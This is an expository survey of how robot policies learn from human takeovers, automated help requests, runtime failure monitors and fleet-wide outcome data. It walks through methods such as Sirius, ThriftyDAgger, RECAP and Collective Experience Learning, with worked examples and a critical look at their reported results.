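*Intervention-weighted regression* (IWR), which Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues developed for remote-controlled robot arms, keeps all the recorded steps but raises the weight of the human corrections, usually a small share of the steps, to about half of the total. It treats all other steps alike, so the training data still includes the wrong actions the robot took before the human reacted, and the original demonstrations lose weight.

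Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, refine this scheme in a system called Sirius. They sort steps into demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot actions and the robot actions just before a takeover. Their operator took about two seconds to react, so they assign the last 15 robot actions before each takeover to the final class. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(c)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\right], \qquad w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

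where $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the log and $P^*(c)$ the share that it should have in training. Sirius sets $P^*$ to one half for corrections and to zero for the actions just before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot actions fill the rest.

The table shows what this means for a log of 10,000 steps, with invented but plausible proportions.

| Class | Steps in the log | Share in HG-DAgger | Share in IWR | Share in Sirius |
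|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 80% | 10.5% | 20% |
| Ordinary robot actions | 7,200 | 0 | 37.9% | 30% |
| Just before a takeover | 300 | 0 | 1.6% | 0 |
| Corrections | 500 | 20% | 50% | 50% |

In Sirius, each correction step in this example counts ten times as much as it would without weights. If the 500 correction steps come from 20 takeovers, each takeover accounts for an average of 2.5 percent of the total training weight, so a single clumsy one can noticeably worsen the learned controller.

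### Sirius over three rounds

In Sirius, one policy controls the robot arm under supervision while the next one trains on the data from earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated tasks (fitting a nut and hanging a tool) and two real ones (placing gears on their shafts and packing a coffee pod). They started with 30 to 80 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds. Each round ended when the number of new correction steps reached a third of the number of demonstration steps, so every method received the same amount of human help.

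Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with IWR and with two methods trained on Sirius's own logs: ordinary behaviour cloning and a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each recorded action. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate without human help on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report an advantage over the best earlier methods of 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on the real robot. Behaviour cloning did worse because it copied the mistakes in the log. The reinforcement learning method could not estimate useful values, which the researchers attribute to the data. With a person ready to step in, nearly every recorded run succeeds, so the outcomes give little information about which actions were good.

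Two further tests support the weights. In simulation, the policy performed best when corrections had half the total weight. A lower weight made too little use of the corrections, and a higher one reduced the variety of the data. Treating any of the special classes as ordinary robot actions also made the policy worse.

Corrections were also the most useful data to keep. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 runs, about 15 percent of the log for the nut task. When they discarded the runs with the fewest human actions first, the policy did at least as well as with the full log and reached a 90 percent success rate in half the training time. Discarding the oldest, newest or randomly chosen runs did not work as well.

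The person's share of the work fell from round to round on all four tasks, and fell further with Sirius than with IWR. On the nut task, takeovers became rarer and shorter. However, the operator still had to watch the robot the whole time, and Liu and colleagues did not measure mental workload. One operator did all the takeovers for each task.

### Who decides when the human steps in

In HG-DAgger and Sirius, the human decides when to take over, so someone has to watch a cart for the full hour even if it needs only 30 seconds of help. People also become less vigilant when little happens. The human must be able to react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues warn against using HG-DAgger where an expert cannot recognise danger and respond in time.

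The alternative is to let the robot request help. At each step, a program calculates a score and calls the person when the score passes a threshold. Several methods differ mainly in what the score measures:

| Method | Requests help when | Returns control when |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | the policy's action is likely to be far from the expert's | the gap falls below the same threshold |
| EnsembleDAgger | several versions of the policy disagree | they agree again |
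| LazyDAgger | as in SafeDAgger | the gap falls below a stricter threshold |
| ThriftyDAgger | the state is unfamiliar or failure is likely | the policy agrees with the person and failure is unlikely |

SafeDAgger estimates the gap between the policy's action and the expert's because the expert isn't acting at the time. When the estimate is near the threshold, control can switch back and forth between them. Suppose the cart's driver takes over when the estimated gap reaches 3 degrees. The driver steers briefly, the gap falls to 2.9 degrees, the policy resumes, and the gap soon rises to 3.1. With LazyDAgger, the driver would keep control until the gap had fallen further, for example to 1 degree. The program can measure the gap directly while the driver is steering.

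Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that distance from the expert's path is a poor measure of danger. A gripper moving through empty space can deviate by several centimetres without harm, but a few millimetres matter when it closes on an object.

EnsembleDAgger trains several neural networks on the same task and measures how much their actions vary. The actions differ more in states with fewer training examples, so disagreement indicates how unfamiliar a state is, much like $\sigma$ in Gaussian process regression. But familiar states can also be difficult. For example, a cart may have passed through a narrow gate so many times that the networks agree on what to do, yet still scrape the post on one pass in twenty.

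### Novelty and risk in ThriftyDAgger

ThriftyDAgger uses both disagreement within an ensemble and an estimate of the risk of failure. It trains a function $\hat Q(s,a)$ to predict the chance that the policy will complete the task from state $s$ after action $a$, discounted so that later success counts for less. The risk is $1 - \hat Q(s,a)$. It hands control to a person if either the disagreement or the risk is too high, and returns it to the policy when the person's action is close to the policy's and the risk is below its median.

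Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers per run, $L$ the time lost in switching and $I$ the number of human actions per takeover. Their main test was a simulated task in which an arm picked up a ring and threaded it over a cylinder. All policies started from 30 demonstrations. The figures for takeovers and human actions are averages per successful run during training, and the last column gives the success rate of the finished policy without help.

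| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

Behaviour cloning with a similar number of human examples also reached only 24 of 100. ThriftyDAgger fell to 49 without either its novelty score or its risk score.

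Hoque and colleagues conclude that their program hands control to a person at moments at least as informative as those an expert would choose. The table supports this only in part, because ThriftyDAgger also collected about twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger. By their formula, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden only if each switch of control counted as more than about 38 steps. However, the formula leaves out the effort of watching, which HG-DAgger requires throughout. A second test, in which a surgical robot routed a cable around pegs, gives a fairer comparison because the two methods used similar numbers of human actions. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

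### Setting the threshold

Every trigger misses some errors and causes some needless requests, and raising its threshold reduces needless requests but misses more errors. Suppose the cart's program calculates a risk score once a second, and errors begin in 20 of every 1,000 seconds. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 2 in seconds when an error begins and 0 in all others. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 then reduces needless requests from about 156 to about 22 per 1,000 seconds, but increases missed errors from about 3 to about 10 of the 20.

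Now suppose retraining cuts errors to 4 per 1,000 seconds and the scores otherwise stay the same. With a threshold of 1, there are still about 158 needless requests, but the number per detected error rises from 9 to 47. The engineers might reasonably raise the threshold, although more of the remaining errors would then go undetected.

As data accumulate, the networks in an ensemble disagree less, so a threshold chosen for the first policy may almost never trigger a request from the fifth. Kelly and colleagues learn the threshold from takeovers. They record the disagreement at the moment of each takeover and average the last quarter of the values, which come from the policies most like the final one. In simulation, the final policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above this threshold as from states below it. Even a moderate increase in the threshold made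 the program classify dangerous places as safe. The learned value may be somewhat too high, because the driver takes over some time after the error has begun.

Hoque and colleagues set their thresholds from a budget. If the supervisor is willing to receive requests in 1 percent of steps, they set each threshold so that 1 percent of the scores in previously visited states exceed it. There are two scores, so the total can reach 2 percent, and in the ring task it came to 1.94 percent. A budget controls how often the robot asks for help but not how many errors it misses. The highest 1 percent of scores may leave out most of the dangerous states if the policy is poor, and may include none if the policy is good.

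### A monitor trained on takeovers

A threshold on disagreement or risk relates only indirectly to what a supervisor would consider an error. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, train the trigger on the supervisor's own decisions. Their monitor extends Sirius and uses the robot actions just before each takeover, to which Sirius gives no weight.

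In the first round, a person watches the robot throughout. The states just before the person takes over serve as examples of impending failure, so the system can collect these examples without letting the robot fail. A classifier learns to distinguish these states from normal operation and from human corrections. Alongside the policy, the system trains a dynamics model that predicts how a compressed representation of the scene will change, instead of predicting full images.

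From the second round on, the monitor works as follows:

1. From the current state, the dynamics model and the policy generate 200 possible futures, each 10 steps long.
2. If the predicted states are on average too far from any demonstration, the monitor calls the person.
3. Otherwise, the classifier estimates how likely the predicted states are to lead to failure.
4. If the estimate is too high in 5 of the last 10 states, the monitor calls the person.
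5. The person watches and decides whether to take over.

Requiring several warnings in step 4 reduces false alarms from a single odd prediction.

Liu and colleagues held the number of interventions constant across methods and measured how often robot and person together completed the task. These are the success rates in the third round:

| Task | Monitor | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% |
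| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Packing a coffee pod (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Assembling gears (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

The monitor's advantage depends on its first round, in which a person had to watch everything. The monitor also does not fully replace a person watching the robot. In the original Sirius experiments, the robot and operator together packed the coffee pods successfully every time.

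Liu and colleagues also compared the monitor's warnings with the judgement of a person who watched complete runs. The score was the number of steps that both marked as dangerous, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. The monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32 on the four tasks, and ThriftyDAgger between 0.04 and 0.20. If the monitor and the person each mark 100 steps, a score of 0.28 means that both marked about 44 of the same steps.

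The other methods' mistakes show why a fixed threshold is hard to set. ThriftyDAgger's estimated chance of success rose as a task progressed, so the same threshold produced false alarms near the start and missed errors near the end. Its ensemble's predictions also diverged whenever the gripper opened or closed, because the demonstrations varied at those moments. Another method flagged camera images that a neural network reproduced poorly, but a part that has just missed its hole looks almost the same as one that has gone in.

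### Corrections on real robots in 2025

Two systems from 2025 tested corrections on more demanding tasks. RoboCopilot follows HG-DAgger but uses remote controls built like the robot's arms. While the policy is in control, motors keep the controls matched to the robot's arms, so the operator can take over without first aligning them. The operator also feels part of the force on the robot.

In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) keep the policy running while a person corrects it by pushing on a handle attached to the robot's hand, instead of having the person take over fully. A force sensor records the contact forces. A small second policy, called a residual policy, learns to add the person's corrections to the original policy's actions. It runs 50 times a second, while the original policy computes a new plan only once a second.

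| System and task | Data | Comparison | Success with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCopilot, picking metal parts | 12 demonstrations, 24 corrected runs | 67% with 36 demonstrations | 78% |
| RoboCopilot, transporting parts | 10 demonstrations, 10 corrected runs | 58% with 20 demonstrations | 92% |
| RoboCopilot, four-step kitchen task | 15 demonstrations, 30 corrected runs | 0% with 45 demonstrations | 30% |
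| Compliant Residual DAgger, standing books upright | 150 demonstrations, 50 corrected runs | 40% before corrections | 100% |
| Compliant Residual DAgger, fitting a belt | 150 demonstrations, 50 corrected runs | 20% before corrections | 70% |

In the kitchen task, the operator controlled the robot for 52 percent of the steps in RoboCopilot's data, compared with all of them in ordinary demonstrations. There were few trials, and the gain in the picking task amounts to two more successes across 18 test positions. Wu and colleagues also observed that operators deliberately restarted the transport robot from positions where the current policy failed. Some of the gain therefore came from choosing better starting points, which engineers could also do with ordinary demonstrations.

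Xu and colleagues report larger improvements, but much of the gain came from sensing force. The best policy without force information succeeded in 55 percent of trials with the books and 50 percent with the belt. The way people gave corrections also mattered. When the same kind of residual policy learned from full takeovers instead of pushes, it reached 55 and 40 percent, which was still 15 and 20 points better than the original policy.

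Wu and colleagues got their best results by training a new policy from scratch on all the data. When Xu and colleagues did this, success barely changed, falling by 2 points for the books and rising by 5 for the belt. A likely reason is that corrections made up a quarter of Xu's recordings but at least half of Wu's. Xu and colleagues themselves say the original data dominated. Sirius's weights address this imbalance. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the original policy further on the corrections alone, success fell by 30 points for the books and 15 for the belt.

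Xu and colleagues also found that repeated rounds of correction and retraining can make a policy worse. They trained one residual policy on 50 corrected runs of the original policy, and another on 20 such runs followed by three updates, one after every 10 further runs. The first always succeeded with the books, and the second always failed. With each update, the robot's behaviour had become less stable and the person had needed to push harder. The theory behind DAgger supports collecting new data from each new policy, but it assumes that the expert's labels stay good.

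One of their tests confirms the danger of the reaction delay. Giving extra weight to the steps right after a correction began improved the policy, but also giving it to the steps just before the correction made the policy worse.

### Intervening before the error

An operator who could see what the policy was about to do could step in before the error. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the operator a headset that shows the policy's next 1.5 seconds of movement in the real workspace, refreshed every half second. During a takeover, the policy keeps producing plans, which the operator sees but the robot does not carry out. Each rejected plan is therefore paired with the movement the robot made instead from the same state.

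Their method, PHIL, trains on these pairs. Let $\ell(A)$ be the policy's usual imitation loss on an action sequence $A$, $A^-$ the rejected plan and $A^+$ the executed movement. PHIL adds the term

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,[\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+)]\right)$$

to the ordinary loss on the demonstrations. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the term distinguishes the two. The term shrinks as the policy comes to favour the executed movement over the rejected one.

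With five correction runs for each policy, PHIL raised the average success rate of a Diffusion Policy on four real tasks to 70.3 percent, compared with 44.0 percent for HG-DAgger. For a vision-language-action model on three of the tasks, the figures were 76.9 and 57.8 percent. But PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both the timing of the corrections and the training method. Jiang and colleagues separated the two in a further test with few demonstrations. Adding up their results for the four tasks gives these numbers of successes in 100 trials:

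| Corrections in the data | Trained by imitation | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs, operator reacts to what the robot does | 37 | 31 |
| Five runs, operator sees the plan in advance | 40 | 54 |
| Three of the first kind and two of the second | 52 | 12 |

Stepping in early made almost no difference when the policy simply imitated the corrections, and the policy did slightly worse at folding a towel. Early corrections helped when the policy trained on pairs. Simple imitation of a mixture did nearly as well as PHIL, perhaps because the mixture taught the policy both to avoid errors and to recover from them. When the policy trained on pairs, the same mixture made its success rate fall sharply, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mixing depends on the training method.

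Early corrections also made unnecessary recovery movements about ten times rarer. Policies trained on late corrections often made such movements, for example by backing away from an object that they could simply have picked up.

### When a correction is not a correct label

All these methods assume that the actions in a takeover are right for the observations recorded with them. This assumption can fail in several ways.

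People react late, so a cart moving at 1.5 m/s travels 3 m before an operator with a two-second reaction time takes over. The correction then shows how to return from the edge of the aisle, but no example shows the right action at the point where the error began. Sirius's fixed window of 15 actions is an average for one operator. If an operator takes four seconds to notice a subtle error, about half of the wrong actions remain in the log as ordinary robot data. If the operator reacts within a second, the window discards some good actions.

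The first moments of a takeover are also unreliable. Xu and colleagues point out that the operator needs a short time to adjust, particularly with a joystick whose movements do not match the robot's. If the robot is pressing on something and the operator does not immediately apply the same force, the arm jerks, and the log stores the jerk as a human action. Policies trained on such takeovers sometimes made large, erratic movements, such as pulling the fingers away before a book was standing. The unreliability of these first moments conflicts with Xu and colleagues' finding that the steps right after a correction begins are the most valuable, but they obtained that finding with the smoother pushes.

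People are also inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that human experts act partly from memory and may respond differently to the same state at different times. If one driver steers left around a pallet and another steers right, a policy that averages their actions will hit the pallet. Zeng and colleagues' experiments with hidden pauses showed that corrections can introduce such habits into the new data.

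A takeover can also have a cause that the policy cannot observe. Suppose the driver hears a forklift approaching from a side aisle and pulls the cart over. The camera shows a clear aisle, so the recorded example pairs an ordinary view with a sharp turn. Sirius would give this example extra weight and discard the actions just before the takeover, although the policy had done nothing wrong given what it could observe. Nervous supervisors have a similar effect when they take over from a policy that has made no mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk could have influenced their results.

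The hardest errors to correct are those that nobody notices. HG-DAgger adds no training data for them, so the policy gets no example of the right action. IWR and Sirius count them as acceptable robot actions, and training reinforces them. A check at the end of the run catches only errors that spoil the outcome. If the cart regularly scrapes a rack on the side away from the driver but still delivers its load, the log records those runs as successful. A monitor trained on that log will classify the scraping as normal and will not call the driver.

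## Learning from fleets of robots in operation

To correct a robot, a person must watch it and take over in time. A fleet completes far more runs than its supervisors can correct, and many runs contain no takeover. Since 2025, several developers have also trained vision-language-action models on these runs. They use a success-or-failure label for each run instead of an expert's actions.

### The fleet's learning loop

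Suppose a warehouse has 20 carts that share one policy. They improve it in a repeating cycle:

1. Each cart drives with the current policy and records its observations and actions.
2. After each run, a person or an automatic check labels the recording as a success or a failure, and the cart uploads it.
3. A central computer adds the recording to the shared data set and trains the policy further.
4. The carts load the new policy between runs.

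When one cart in a fleet of 20 skids on a wet patch near the loading dock, it supplies training data for the other 19. If each cart meets such a patch once in 100 hours, the fleet records one every five hours on average.

The cycle can run in batches. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence collected several hundred runs at a time, retrained the policy and redeployed it. They started each retraining from the same pretrained model to keep the policy from drifting over several rounds. Xu and colleagues had similarly found that repeated updates made their corrected policy unstable.

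*SOP* (January 2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, makes the cycle continuous. The central computer sends out new weights after every 25 training steps, and the robots load them between runs so that no recording mixes two policies. AgiBot's later system, Learning While Deploying, works similarly. Wang and colleagues timed the later system over eight hours with 16 robots. The median recording was available for training after 41 seconds, and the median new policy reached a robot 38 seconds after release.

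During continuous training, a large amount of new data from one task could crowd out data from the others. The *SOP* system therefore gives every task equal weight. It draws between 20 and 80 percent of each task's examples from the new data, and increases this share when the policy predicts the actions in that data poorly.

### Copying successful runs

A policy can improve by copying its own successes. Suppose a fleet of carts approaches a narrow doorway from the left in half of its runs and from the right in the other half. The carts get through in 90 percent of the runs from the left and 50 percent of those from the right, or 70 percent overall, so 64 percent of the successful runs are from the left. A policy that copies only the successful runs will approach from the left 64 percent of the time and succeed in 76 percent of its runs. After another round of copying, it will succeed in 81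 percent.

No expert has shown the carts which side is better, but the method works only if some carts already approach from the left. It also discards all failed runs and copies every action in a successful run, including a wrong turn that the cart later corrected. RECAP, Learning While Deploying and Collective Experience Learning address these weaknesses in different ways.

### RECAP: labelling actions by their advantage

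RECAP is Amin and colleagues' method. It first trains a *value function* $V$, which predicts from an observation how the rest of the run will go. Each step costs one point, and a failed run incurs a large extra penalty. If success is certain, the value is minus the number of steps left. The *advantage* of an action compares what followed it with the prediction:

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

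Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at each step, normally −1, and $N$ is 50 steps, about a second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts that a cart needs 300 more steps. If it predicts 230 after the next 50 steps, the cart is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction, and the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20. If the cart has turned into the wrong aisle and the new prediction is 290, the advantage is −40. Successful and failed runs can therefore both contain actions with positive and negative advantages.

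RECAP labels each action positive or negative depending on whether its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold, which usually makes about 40 percent of the actions in the new runs positive. The policy then trains by imitation on all the data, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. In operation, it always receives "Advantage: positive". RECAP labels human corrections positive regardless of their estimated advantage, which assumes that the person acted well.

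Suppose that at some spot 60 percent of the recorded actions steer left and 40 percent steer right, and that 10 percent of the left turns and 50 percent of the right turns are positive. Of all the positive actions, 77 percent steer right, so a policy that receives "positive" will steer right 77 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues can sharpen this preference after training with an exponent $\beta$:

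$$\hat\pi(a\mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid I,o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of human and robot behaviour in the data, and $I$ is the positive label. The cart steers right 77 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 94 percent of the time with $\beta = 2$. High values of $\beta$ can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues rely mainly on the threshold.

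An older method, advantage-weighted regression, gives high-advantage actions more weight in training, much as Sirius does with corrections. When Amin and colleagues tried it on the same laundry data, the resulting policy had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly than RECAP's. They argue that weighting in effect discards much of the data, whereas a label lets the policy train on all of it.

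### Laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots. In each case, they compared the resulting model with the same pretrained model further trained on demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | New runs without corrections | New runs with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 in two rounds | none | up by half |
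| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | more than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | more than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 1,200 in two rounds | 720 in two rounds | about doubled |

The failure rate fell by about half for varied laundry and espresso. The final policy succeeded in at least 90 percent of runs on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested on one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and rose only after the second.

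Fewer failures explain only part of the gain in throughput. If success rose from 70 to 85 percent, for example, that alone would raise throughput by about a fifth, so much of the doubling must have come from faster work. Corrections are poorly suited to making a robot faster, because the operator interrupts the task by taking over. Operators also found it hard to correct the T-shirt policy at all as it approached their own speed.

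Another test targeted a single mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds, the policy folded the shirt correctly in 97 percent of runs. Amin and colleagues describe this in the main text as learning without corrections, but their appendix lists about 1,000 runs without corrections and 658 with them. The result shows that RECAP can remove a specific error, but not that outcome labels alone are enough. The test with T-shirts and shorts is better evidence that they are, because nobody corrected those runs.

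### Three hours of practice against 80 hours of demonstrations

The *SOP* experiments used a grocery-restocking task to compare training on the fleet's own runs with training on more demonstrations. The starting policy had been trained on half of a data set of about 160 hours. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 percent, while three hours of on-policy data from the fleet raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 percent.

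The three hours are elapsed time, and the paper does not state how many robots collected the data for this comparison. Its smaller experiments used at most four. With four robots, the total would be 12 robot-hours, and each would have added about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for each hour of demonstrations. Only 100 hours of the 160-hour data set cover groceries. If the additional 80 hours had the same mix, about 50 of them covered the tested task, which would narrow the gap slightly.

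A human supervisor also took part in this experiment through HG-DAgger, so the new data included corrections. The comparison therefore supports collecting expert actions in the states that the policy reaches, as DAgger's theory recommends, but it does not show what the robots could have learned without an expert.

The 40 test objects were also familiar, because AgiBot's researchers drew them from the same pool of more than 500 that supplied the original training data. Typically, about 70 percent of them (28) came up again during the on-policy sessions. The paper gives no separate success rate for the other 12, so the improvement may be smaller on objects the fleet has not practised with, and it could be smaller still on products new to the store.

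In the main experiment, ten robots trained one policy on groceries, laundry and boxes for three hours. With HG-DAgger, the policy reached success rates of 94 to 98 percent. With RECAP it did worse, especially on groceries. AgiBot's researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning a good value function for so many objects. They also kept RECAP's value function fixed during the three hours, whereas the original method retrains it after each round. The throughput figures in *SOP* count every finished run, including failures, so they are not comparable with those for π*0.6.

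### Learning While Deploying: improving actions with a critic

RECAP makes the better actions in its recorded data more likely. Wang and colleagues' method also estimates how changing an action would affect the outcome. It trains a *critic* $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the discounted chance of success after an action. The method uses this critic to change the policy, whereas ThriftyDAgger uses a similar function to measure risk and decide when to call a person.

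The robot plans in chunks of 30 actions, or one second. The only reward is the 1 that a successful run earns at its end. For each chunk in the data, the critic trains towards the target

$$y = r_t + \gamma^{H}\,\text{Quant}_\tau\big(V(s_{t+H})\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward during the chunk, $H$ its length and $\gamma$ the discount per step. In tea making, serving the cups leads directly to success, so it gains a high value first. Pouring the tea leads to serving it and gains value next. A four-minute run has 240 chunks, so one-chunk steps carry this information backwards slowly. For the long tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore used ten-chunk steps in the first stage of training.

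$V$ is a distribution of the critic's values for recorded actions in a state, and $\text{Quant}_\tau$ is its $\tau$-quantile. Suppose seven of ten recorded actions have a value of 0.2 and three have a value of 0.9. The average is 0.41, but the 80th percentile is 0.9, which is the value a policy could get by choosing one of the better actions. High values may also be errors of the critic, so the system uses a lower percentile in states where the distribution is more spread out.

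The policy then shifts towards

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is a policy trained on demonstrations and $\lambda$ limits how far the new policy departs from it. In practice, the system calculates in which direction a small change to an action would raise $Q$ and trains the policy to move that way. It can thus improve on every recorded action, but a critic that overrates untried actions will mislead it.

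Wang and colleagues first trained the policy and critic on 652.5 hours of data: 336.6 hours of demonstrations, 128 hours of runs by earlier policies and 187.9 hours in which people deliberately explored failures. Then 16 robots practised eight tasks for four hours, which yielded about 60 robot-hours. Operators took over when necessary. Four of the tasks involved restocking groceries, and the other four were making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes.

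| Method | Groceries: average success rate | Long tasks: average step score |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% |
| Learning While Deploying, before practice | 97% | 79% |
| Learning While Deploying, after practice | 99% | 91% |

The paper's headline figure of 95 percent averages results from eight tasks that are scored in two different ways. A grocery run either succeeds or fails. On the long tasks, each step earns a full point, or half a point if it took a second try or had a minor flaw. With six steps, the average score is about 92 percent if every run includes one second try, but also if half the runs fail one step completely and the rest are flawless. The 91 percent score for making tea is therefore not the share of runs that made the tea properly.

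The clearest evidence that practice helps is the rise from 79 to 91 percent, because the method stayed nearly the same. The gap to RECAP and HG-DAgger also reflects a difference in data, since neither was trained on the hours in which people explored failures. How the critic handled the data also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the critic's distribution with a single estimate, practice raised the score on the long tasks only from 72 to 78 percent.

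### Collective Experience Learning: practising what comes before failures

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) dispenses with value functions. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, copies only successful runs but uses failed ones to choose which parts to practise:

1. Take up to three seconds of a failed run, ending a third of a second before the recording stops.
2. Search all stored successful runs for the stretch most similar in camera images and joint positions. The stretch may last up to twice as long.
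3. Select the ten runs with the closest matches, and extend each stretch by a second at both ends.
4. Train more often on the actions in these stretches.

If one cart gets stuck at a doorway, the search finds other carts that stood in nearly the same place and got through. Their actions become the training targets, and the policy never copies the failed run. Let $w_i$ be the priority of an action chunk, which determines how often training uses it. After each search, the system sets

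$$w_i \leftarrow \rho\,w_i + \sum_R \frac{|A_i\cap R|}{H},$$

where $\rho$ makes old priorities fade, $|A_i \cap R|$ is the number of frames that chunk $A_i$ shares with a selected stretch $R$, and $H$ is the chunk's length. Suppose all priorities start at 1 and $\rho$ is 0.9. After three searches, a chunk that lay entirely within one selected stretch each time has a priority of 3.44, and one that was never in a selected stretch has 0.73. Training then uses the first chunk almost five times as often.

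The paper proves that one sufficiently small training step of this kind raises the success rate more than copying all successes equally. The proof assumes that the successful runs come from the current policy, that the stages of a task are independent and that the searches favour the stages where failures are most common. A search window of three seconds may violate the last assumption. If a robot picks up the wrong part and fails a minute later when fitting it, the search finds examples of successful fitting, not of choosing the right part. The method also helps little with a difficulty that no robot has ever overcome.

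The researchers tested the method on five tasks with up to 96 robots, starting from policies already trained on demonstrations and HG-DAgger corrections. With the largest fleet for each task, success rates reached 93.3 to 99.2 percent. In phone packaging, 96 robots raised the rate from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. Each rate comes from 120 trials, so failures fell from 25 to 2, though so few failures leave the true rate uncertain. The researchers split the trials evenly between two robots that had collected no training data, so the policy had not simply adapted to the quirks of the robots that collected it.

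### What more robots add

A larger fleet collects more data in the same time and meets more varied conditions. The *SOP* experiments measured the combined effect of these two advantages on grocery restocking with one, two and four robots. The last column multiplies the time by the number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
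| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots reached an 80 percent success rate only 2.4 times as fast as one, although AgiBot's researchers call the speed-up approximately linear. The four robots used 65 percent more robot time in total. They would help a company that wants a better policy by the end of the day, but a company that pays by the robot-hour would spend less to reach the same success rate with one robot.

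The researchers suggest that a larger fleet also keeps the policy from adapting too closely to one workstation. The experiment cannot confirm this, because four robots collected about four times as much data as one. Comparing 12 hours on one robot with three hours on each of four would test the explanation. Collective Experience Learning also held the time per robot fixed when it tested fleet size. Its larger fleets generally did better, but they too had more data.

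A large fleet also needs a way to recover from faults. During the run with 96 robots, a fault interrupted one of the robots every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted the affected robot's software while the others continued, and faults took up only 1.3 percent of the total robot time.

### The human work that remains

None of these systems learns without people, but they need them for different things.

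| System | Human data before practice | Human work during practice |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | demonstrations | success labels, resets, corrections on most tasks |
| *SOP* with HG-DAgger | about 160 hours of demonstrations | corrections, resets |
| Learning While Deploying | 336.6 hours of demonstrations, 187.9 hours of exploring failures | corrections |
| Collective Experience Learning | demonstrations and corrections | success labels, resets |

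A *reset* returns the scene to its starting condition, for example by unfolding the shirt. In phone packaging, each robot produced a labelled run about every four minutes, so 96 robots needed about 24 labels and 24 resets a minute. If one label and one reset together took 20 seconds, the work would need eight people. That is fewer than the 96 needed to watch one robot each, but the number still grows in proportion to the fleet. In a real workplace, some resets would be unnecessary because the next phone or shirt arrives anyway.

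Success labels also determine what the policy learns to avoid. Amin and colleagues' raters combine their judgements of several aspects of quality into one label. If the label does not reflect damage such as a scraped rack, all three ways of learning from outcomes can reinforce the behaviour that causes it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly account for safety.

### Tests by other groups and work outside the laboratory

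The main results for all four systems come from their developers. Wang and colleagues at AgiBot, which had a competing method to promote, also partially tested RECAP for their comparison. Compared with training on demonstrations alone, two rounds of practice without corrections raised RECAP's score from 64 to 84 percent for tea and from 66 to 82 percent for juice, but by only one point for cocktails and not at all for shoes. This supports the claim that robots can learn from outcomes without new expert actions, although the benefit varied greatly between tasks. The test was not an exact replication, because AgiBot used a different pretrained model, trained one policy for all eight tasks and set a single advantage threshold, whereas Amin and colleagues set one for each task.

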